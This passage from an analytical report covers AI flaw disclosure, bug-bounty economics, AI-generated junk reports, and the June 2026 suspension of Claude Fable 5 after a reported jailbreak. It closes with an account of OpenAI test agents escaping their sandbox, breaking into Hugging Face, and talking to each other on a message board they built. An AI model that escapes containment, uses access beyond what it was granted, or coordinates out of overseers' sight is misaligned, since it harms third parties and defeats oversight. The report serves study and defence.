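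A shared form still depends on the finder knowing which models to list. Carnegie Mellon's Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that reporters don't check every vendor for the same weakness. CERT/CC can fill this gap. Its staff review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the firms that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue and publish a note about it.

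FLARE-AI is in use only as a demonstration. When Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a file and a list of recipients, and the finder had to send the report. Carnegie Mellon describes a connection to CERT/CC's system, but neither Carnegie Mellon nor Zhu and colleagues say how many reports have gone through. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI covers more kinds of information than any of the 12 systems, but its designers chose which kinds to count.

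### Deadlines for ordinary software

Even when a report reaches the right company, the company may not act on it. Security researchers therefore set a date on which they will publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 is therefore published on day 77.

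Vendors fix most issues before the deadline. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 issues since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. These figures don't show how many issues vendors would have fixed as quickly without a deadline.

AI is now shortening these periods. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) cuts the time for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Project Zero will reach 30 days a year later.

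| Who sets the deadline | When it applies | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Until February 2027 | 90 |
| Project Zero | From 2 February 2027 | 60 |
| Project Zero | From 3 January 2028 | 30 |
| Anthropic | Reports made before 2027 | 90 |
| Anthropic | Reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws that it uses Claude to find in other organisations' software, but not to flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's own products, for which its security policy sets no deadline.

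Anthropic argues that the 90-day norm rested on the assumptions that people write patches at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug soon. The benefit of a shorter deadline depends heavily on the second assumption. If someone else has a 1% chance of finding a bug each day, it has only a 40% chance of staying secret for 90 days, compared with 74% for 30 days. If the daily chance is 0.1%, those chances rise to 91% and 97%, so the shorter deadline helps little. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery than before but gives no rate.

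The burden falls on the software's maintainers, some of whom are volunteers. Anthropic promises to send a patch or workaround where possible and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. It will also allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in power plants or other critical infrastructure. It keeps its seven-day limit for any flaw that attackers are already using.

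### Why models fit these deadlines poorly

Disclosure deadlines work for software because a vendor can usually fix the fault and send users a patch in time, so publishing the details does limited harm. An AI developer may not be able to retrain a model within 90 days, let alone 30, because it also has to check that the new version hasn't lost useful abilities or gained other flaws.

Developers and researchers disagree about how long it has to take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's quick retraining of its classifiers partly supports their reply. A developer with good filters can probably make a first fix within 30 days, but a fix that also holds against new attacks may take much longer.

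It is also harder to tell when a model is fixed. A filter may block one wording of an attack and miss another, so staff can only measure how often the attacks they have tried succeed. Suppose Alder's new filter reduces the success rate of the calendar attack from 60% to 2%. A criminal who sends 10,000 invitations would still succeed about 200 times. A deadline for fixing a model therefore needs a target as well as a date. The target could be a maximum success rate against rewordings the developer hasn't seen.

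Cedar can release a corrected model, but it also has to deal with the copies people have already downloaded, which it can't recall. A firm that uses Cedar's model as an assistant could be a victim of the calendar attack, so it has good reason to switch to the new version once it hears about the flaw. But somebody who wants a jailbroken model for help with a weapon will keep the old one, so no deadline makes it safe to publish the jailbreak method. Other developers may also have built new models from Cedar's, and these may have inherited the flaw. Longpre and colleagues have yet to extend FLARE-AI to flaws that spread in this way.

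One solution is to publish the existence of a flaw on a fixed date and keep the working attack secret for longer. Project Zero already does something similar. Since July 2025, it has published the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Customers could then learn that a developer had left a serious flaw open for six months, but not how to exploit it.

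### Reports written by machines

All of these steps depend on staff having time to read the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, lost patience with their bug bounty. It had opened in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it would stop on 31 January.

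The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed AI-written nonsense, worse reports from humans, and people who exaggerated minor bugs. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent half an hour or more each on every report. Even at half an hour, each real vulnerability would have taken about 10 to 13 hours of work at the old rate and 30 to 40 at the new one.

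The maintainers had tried milder remedies. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, they required reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public ridicule helped a little. They also banned offenders, but those people could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but that doesn't deter someone with a new account either.

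Stenberg rejected an entry fee, though one could discourage careless reports. Curl's average reward was about $1,220, so a careless reporter with a 1% chance of being right could expect about $12 per report. A $20 deposit, returned only for valid reports, would turn this into an expected loss of about $8. A careful reporter with a 15% chance could still expect to make about $166. But the project would have to handle international payments and disputes, and the fee might deter some people with real findings.

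Curl's trouble looked unusual at first, because HackerOne's figures showed that reports to similar projects, including Ruby and Node.js, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. Google then had the same problem in its bounty for open-source software, and in March 2026 it began to demand stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) called this a ban on AI-generated reports, but the statement it quotes only raises the standard of proof.

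The new standard evidently wasn't enough, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme. The reason was a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The programme still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and Google may take some product reports through its cloud bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

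Automated checking looks more promising than trying to detect AI writing. If a report includes a small program that triggers the bug, a computer can run it before anyone reads the report. Google now tells bug hunters in some other programmes that the best reports contain only such a program and the files needed to check it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Polished writing used to suggest that a reporter had done some work, but AI can now produce it with almost no effort from the reporter.

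An AI developer could likewise run each reported prompt 20 times and reject those that never work, provided its threshold doesn't exclude rare but serious failures. This would remove many invented jailbreaks. Staff would still have to judge whether an answer was dangerous, and the automatic grader in Anthropic's first bounty often gave answers points for length.

A complete ban on AI would also lose real findings. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects coverage of the decision, cites a Swedish news report according to which Stenberg knows of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. Better filtering also doesn't help maintainers who have too many valid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid for curl's rewards, paused in 2026, and Node.js had to stop paying rewards as a result. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding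 Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that discovery had outgrown open-source projects' capacity to fix what people found.

Large companies can raise their capacity more easily than small projects. TechRadar reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in September's. Small projects may now benefit more from money for repairs than from larger bounties. In March, a group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, partly to help maintainers deal with bad reports.

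### What developers tell one another

Developers have good reason to share jailbreaks, since attacks that beat the strongest model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on competing models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask for public figures on how much the members use it. Without those figures, the finder of the calendar flaw couldn't assume that a report to Alder would reach Birch. Cedar might not even be a member.

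Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about risks. A warning helps a competitor, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who fear that written records of a risk could help people sue the developer for negligence.

Public databases reach organisations outside such agreements. The AI Incident Database gathers cases that have appeared in the news, while the AI Vulnerability Database also takes flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone. A hospital choosing a chatbot could look up how similar products have failed. But a database built from news stories will miss harms that no journalist noticed, and the number of entries may rise because of greater press attention. A public database also can't safely hold a working jailbreak.

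A clearinghouse could handle the secret part of reporting. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a centre that would send standard reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a version that would also grade jailbreaks on a common scale, notify developers and governments at the same time, and pay finders from a fund that developers pay into. It would publish how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

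Such a body would attract thieves because it would hold reports of many unrepaired flaws, and developers would have to accept grades they couldn't overrule. Developers could publish their own repair times without waiting for the body to be set up, since those figures needn't reveal any prompts.

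## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after an outside report

In June 2026, two days after Anthropic launched its newest model, Claude Fable 5, the US government received a report of a jailbreak in it. Developers and officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide the next day. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

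### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests.

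Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable. They found a way past some of its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another matter. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the finding, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies, which it does not name, called senior officials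 that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, without any details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had blocked all users' access.

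### Whether Anthropic had the report first

Amazon probably told Anthropic about the report before Jassy's call. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and describe the events in that order, but they give no date, and Amazon says it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. The model the researchers tested had come out only that Tuesday, so Anthropic had the report for at most about two days before Bessent heard of it.

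Vendors usually get far more time under coordinated disclosure, but those deadlines govern publication, and Amazon published nothing. Disclosure rules offer much less guidance on private warnings to a government.

The government's handling made matters worse, because Anthropic had to answer a national security order without being sure it had the right report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that Friday night, complained that the company had received only verbal evidence. It said Anthropic had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis of the order.

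It is also unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative (Fortune, 2026). If the White House requested them, Jassy's call looks more like delivering a result than leaking a partner's flaw.

Amazon's report may not have been the only cause of the suspension. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* account that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked.

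AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (2026), a short summary of a *WIRED* report, says the NSA had itself found ways around the limits on cyber, chemistry and biology. If true, this would make the government's case much stronger, but the claim is second-hand, and Anthropic's account of the repair covers only the cyber technique.

### Two arguments about what the jailbreak proved

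Anthropic first defended itself by citing the testing it had arranged before launch. In its Friday statement, it said that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence about how many narrow jailbreaks remain. Amazon's technique was narrow, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks.

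The second defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the exercise was easy. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Because weaker models can pass this test, it cannot show how much more a stronger model would do once someone had bypassed its safeguards.

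The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment to test whether the jailbreak gave a real advantage. It would use real, unpatched code containing a vulnerability that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One person would attack the code through Fable with the reported technique, without knowing where to look, and others would try with the two weaker models. If the Fable user did no better than the others, the answer would be no. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it does not settle the question.

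The government never published its reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not released the order either, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation. He wrote that the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to New Kerala (2026), he also questioned how a jailbreak could be minor if it unlocked a model that Anthropic itself had promoted as a cyberweapon.

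Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks presenting this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is not a first-hand account. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the refusal, but it also quotes someone familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the company's first position was that the issue wasn't real. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic offered to keep talking but would not take down the model over a flaw it considered trivial.

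Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the launch. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable, but a source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that the government did not object after several notices. Officials complained that Anthropic had not honoured a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

Anthropic's first statement mentioned "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but omitted the exploit code, which the company included in its account 18 days later. Anthropic has since published a list of what Fable's classifiers should stop, and the list includes exploit development. Officials could therefore fairly call the result a failure of the safeguards, even if any attacker could have got the same code from a weaker model.

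### What outside researchers thought

Moussouris called the order misguided. She helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She believed that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing software. She and other security professionals asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to lift the controls.

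Her opinion carries weight because she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. If she was right, her colleagues signed the letter without having seen the report, and Anthropic had chosen the report's only independent reader. She told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Other researchers were less reassured. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, described Fable as the "supposed safe version" of Mythos and remarked that people had got past its restriction within days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous if it works in a high-risk field, though they call this jailbreak "alleged" and don't defend the shutdown. This is a fair objection to treating a narrow jailbreak as a minor one, since a criminal who wants to break into one kind of system needs only a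 method that works on that system.

Lawyers and former officials objected to the use of export powers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for a model that people use over the internet. According to Paubox, Christopher Padilla, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said the order showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The order also threatened to shut out UK AISI, one of the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards.

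### The way back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic argued that it had already dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had tested the company's changes and judged them inadequate, and Anthropic had to make further changes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

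On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos, the less restricted model, came back first; officials could decide exactly who received it, while Fable would go to anyone with an account. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

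Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the remaining cases may yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company does not say how many attempts the figure is based on or whether it includes reworded versions. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it leaves out the earlier rejection that the US official described.

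When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, so the new classifier does little to keep those results from an attacker. Its value depends on what else the technique could have gotten Fable to produce, which nobody has publicly measured.

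Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users had already found Fable too restrictive before the shutdown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The company published refusal rates for its biology classifiers but not for this one, so customers cannot judge how serious the drawback is. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. By Anthropic's figures, she was wrong about the first part, at least for this technique, and right about the second.

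Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The classifiers are also meant to block penetration testing and bug bounty work until the company has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. Fable may therefore refuse to help a bounty hunter look for holes in somebody else's software.

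### New channels for reports

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks in Fable. This filled a gap, since a narrow cyber technique would not have qualified for Anthropic's model safety bounty. Neither of the company's two posts about the new programme mentions a reward, so the programme is a reporting channel rather than a bounty unless Anthropic pays for reports under terms it has not announced there.

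The company is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying a first defence as soon as it confirms the severity.

Anthropic has promised the government more. It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and its staff will work beside the testers. The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will also contribute computing power for government research and join the software vulnerability clearinghouse created by the June executive order. These are voluntary commitments by one developer. In early July OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to officials every day, and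 people involved told Axios that a clear process with timelines for approving future models needed much more work.

### The draft severity scale

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it soon after Fable's return. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its website as an early draft. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

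An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results to find its level.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
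| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which the assessor can raise if, for example, a narrow jailbreak reveals a grave new flaw in widely used software or a weakness will take a long time to fix.

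Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, since every scanner detects the flaw. This criterion makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it means that a jailbreak of one developer's model is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

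A finding also scores higher if the finder publishes it than if they keep it quiet, so a company that based its rewards on the total score would pay finders more for going public.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws, and urges practitioners to pay attention to it. A common score would have helped in June by making clear where the two sides disagreed. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding showed no capability gain and was a CJS-0. Officials thought it provided a way to reach Mythos's abilities, which would put it much higher. Using the scale would have led both sides towards an experiment like thezvi's, but it doesn't specify who should run the experiment or who decides when a developer and a government interpret the result differently.

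### Whether the next finder will report

Without a shared scale, the response to a jailbreak report depended heavily on who made it. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply when he reported a universal jailbreak of xAI's model. Amazon's report of a narrow jailbreak reached a cabinet member in a conversation between two powerful men, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to Claude Fable 5.

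Companies with contacts in government may conclude that calling officials in Washington gets faster results than emailing the developer. That could encourage warnings that would otherwise be ignored, but it could also tempt a company to exaggerate a competitor's flaw. The identities and motives of the other five callers are still unknown.

For companies that depend on each other, the case is more of a deterrent to reporting. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". A partner that wanted only a quick repair might hesitate to put in writing a finding that could get the product it had invested in shut down. Nobody has published figures on whether such reports have become more or less common since June.

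Developers now have a stronger motive to dispute jailbreak reports, because they could lose their main product over a confirmed one. In the same week, a hacker claimed a different jailbreak of Fable, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may have been right, but it also had much to gain from disputing the claim.

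An independent researcher at least has somewhere to send a cyber jailbreak, and a better chance that someone will read it promptly. What happens next is harder to predict, because Anthropic has promised to tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks but did not define "significant" in the post making that promise, or say there whether the finder will be told.

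## What these programmes catch and what they miss

Five questions help in judging a bounty, a contest or a government test.

| Question | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| What was in scope? | The product and version, the kinds of flaw that counted, and which safeguards were on |
| Who tested, and for how long? | The number of active testers, their skills, their hours and what they could see |
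| What did they find? | Valid flaws by severity, with counts of duplicate and rejected reports |
| What did the developer fix? | The dates of the fixes and the results of repeat tests |
| What turned up elsewhere later? | Flaws that attackers, other researchers or the developer's own staff found afterwards, in this product or a similar one |

A good test case for these programmes is a ChatGPT flaw that researchers at the security company Parameter reported to OpenAI on 18 October 2026. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains that if a signed-in user opened a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation, the sender could read the user's private chats and act from the user's account. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI reproduced the flaw, raised its priority on 21 October and had blocked the attack in the web versions of ChatGPT by 26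 October. Parameter tested only on its own researchers' accounts and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users.

The flaw was in scope, skilled people found it, and OpenAI fixed it in eight days. But part of the fault lay in MathLive, a software library for typing formulas, and its developers did not release a safer default setting until 31 October. Parameter had published the details three days earlier, so other websites that used the library may have been exposed in between.

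### The published totals

Companies publish the number of flaws they have paid for more often than they publish who looked for them or how long it took.

| Programme | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | First day, April 2023 | 14 accepted vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's security bounty | April 2023 to March 2025 | 209 rewarded reports |
| OpenAI's security bounty | April 2023 to March 2026 | 409 rewarded vulnerabilities |
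| OpenAI's safety bounty | Up to about mid-2026 | 6 rewarded vulnerabilities |
| Google's main and cloud bounties | 2023 and 2024 | 957 distinct vulnerabilities |
| curl's bounty | April 2019 to January 2026 | 87 confirmed vulnerabilities |

OpenAI had paid for 209 flaws after two years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 after three, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That works out to about nine a month in the first two years and about 17 a month in the third. The increase doesn't mean that OpenAI's products became less secure, because the top reward rose fivefold at the start of the third year and the company also released new products for people to attack, such as ChatGPT Agent.

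Microsoft's monthly security updates are another example of how the number of flaws found can depend on the effort put into searching. TechRadar reports that the company fixed 167 flaws in April 2026, more than twice as many as in March, around the time it began using Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws. Most of the flaws fixed in April had presumably existed in March too.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that OpenAI's safety bounty had six rewarded vulnerabilities and an average payout of $250, the programme's minimum, over the previous three months. The count probably dates from between April and July 2026, because the post treats OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty as still open. The post also dates the safety programme from July 2025, eight months before the public announcement, so OpenAI may have run it privately first.

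### Why a count can be low

The post's author thinks the most likely reason for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. But there are other possible reasons, and a programme's records could help tell them apart.

| Reason for a low count | What the records would probably contain |
|---|---|
| The system is robust | Many hours of work by skilled testers, and many failed attacks |
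| Few people are looking | Few reports of any kind |
| The scope is narrow | Many reports that staff rejected as out of scope |
| The developer finds flaws first | Many valid reports that staff closed as already known |

According to the post, OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it has accepted or rejected, or why. Robustness alone is a doubtful explanation, because people hijacked every model they attacked in Gray Swan's public contests, and US CAISI took over ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Those contests used simulated jobs, though, and a finished product may have defences that a bare model lacks.

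Low pay is a simpler explanation. A hunter who expects $250 and wants to earn $50 an hour can spend only five hours per accepted report, including time on ideas that fail. Hunters may choose to work on account takeovers instead.

The programme's narrow scope and its 50% threshold for prompt injections probably matter as well. The forum post quotes a slightly softer rule, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can prove they aren't flukes. The author still considers the threshold far too high, because a serious attack can do a lot of damage even if it works only once. The author also asks OpenAI to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid, which would help bounty hunters decide whether to take part and everyone else interpret the count.

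A developer's own searches will increasingly affect how many flaws outsiders report through its bounty. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If it works well, outsiders will report fewer flaws because fewer are left. Someone who saw only the bounty's total couldn't tell whether it fell for this reason or because hunters lost interest.

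### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two teams can estimate what testers have missed by examining the same version separately and comparing the flaws they find. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging one catch, releasing it and counting the tagged fish in the next.

Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and five flaws are on both lists. The first team has found a third of the second team's flaws. If it has also found about a third of all the flaws in the product, the total is about 60:

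(20 × 15) ÷ 5 = 60

Between them, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 are still unfound.

An estimate that depends on five shared flaws is rough. With three shared flaws, the estimated total would have been 100, and with eight, about 38. The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that neither team's finds affect the other's. In practice, two teams may find many of the same flaws because they have read the same papers, use the same tools and try the same obvious attacks first. This larger overlap makes the estimate too low.

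The error can be large. In a product with 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, each team might have a 70% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team would find 18 flaws, and 10 would be on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 32. Since the teams would have found 26 between them, the developer would think about six remained, when the true number is 74.

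It's therefore best to choose teams that work differently, such as a group of security engineers and a group of biologists, and to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high if the organiser gives the teams different parts of the product, because they're then unlikely to find the same flaws. Jailbreaks cause a similar problem, because a judge who counts each rewording as a separate flaw will see too little overlap.

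Duplicate reports already provide some of the necessary data. A valid duplicate shows that two people found the same flaw separately, though staff usually regard duplicates as a waste of time. If nearly all new valid reports are duplicates, hunters are probably running out of flaws they know how to find. A developer could publish the share of valid reports that are duplicates each year without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Readers would still learn little from it about flaws that can only be found with a method nobody has tried.

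### What researchers have learned from software bounties

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for Chrome, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. Both programmes looked like good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's, so roughly three-quarters came from other sources.

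The average reward was about $1,160 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Google usually paid little but offered a chance of a much larger reward, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount. Google's programme found more than twice as many flaws for the money, but the browsers were different products, and Chrome may have had more flaws to find. OpenAI's current scheme resembles Google's, with modest rewards for most flaws and a much larger one for an exceptional find.

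The 2016 analysis that linked discoveries to the number of enrolled researchers also helps to explain why older bounties may yield fewer bugs. Each researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme drops quickly, and companies can hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to new programmes, where easy bugs remain. A drop in reports may mean that a company's product has become safer or that its best researchers have left.

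Higher rewards can bring some of them back. In July 2024, Google raised its rewards for the highest-impact flaws by up to 200%. Wang and colleagues found that the company then received more high-value bugs, partly because experienced hunters shifted their attention and partly because skilled newcomers joined. OpenAI's increase of November 2026 may have a similar effect.

These studies measured reports and costs but could not count unreported flaws. They also examined only conventional vulnerabilities, so their results may not carry over to safety bounties. The forum post asks developers to estimate how much their own programmes help, because those programmes may make very little difference.

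### The break-ins of 2026

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, which no bounty hunters were examining. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, running as agents, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The test environment was supposed to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

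OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board they made.

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what had happened.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
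| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool noticed suspicious activity in the research network | Staff traced it to a cyber test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a service the agents were using | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down, made fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
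| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
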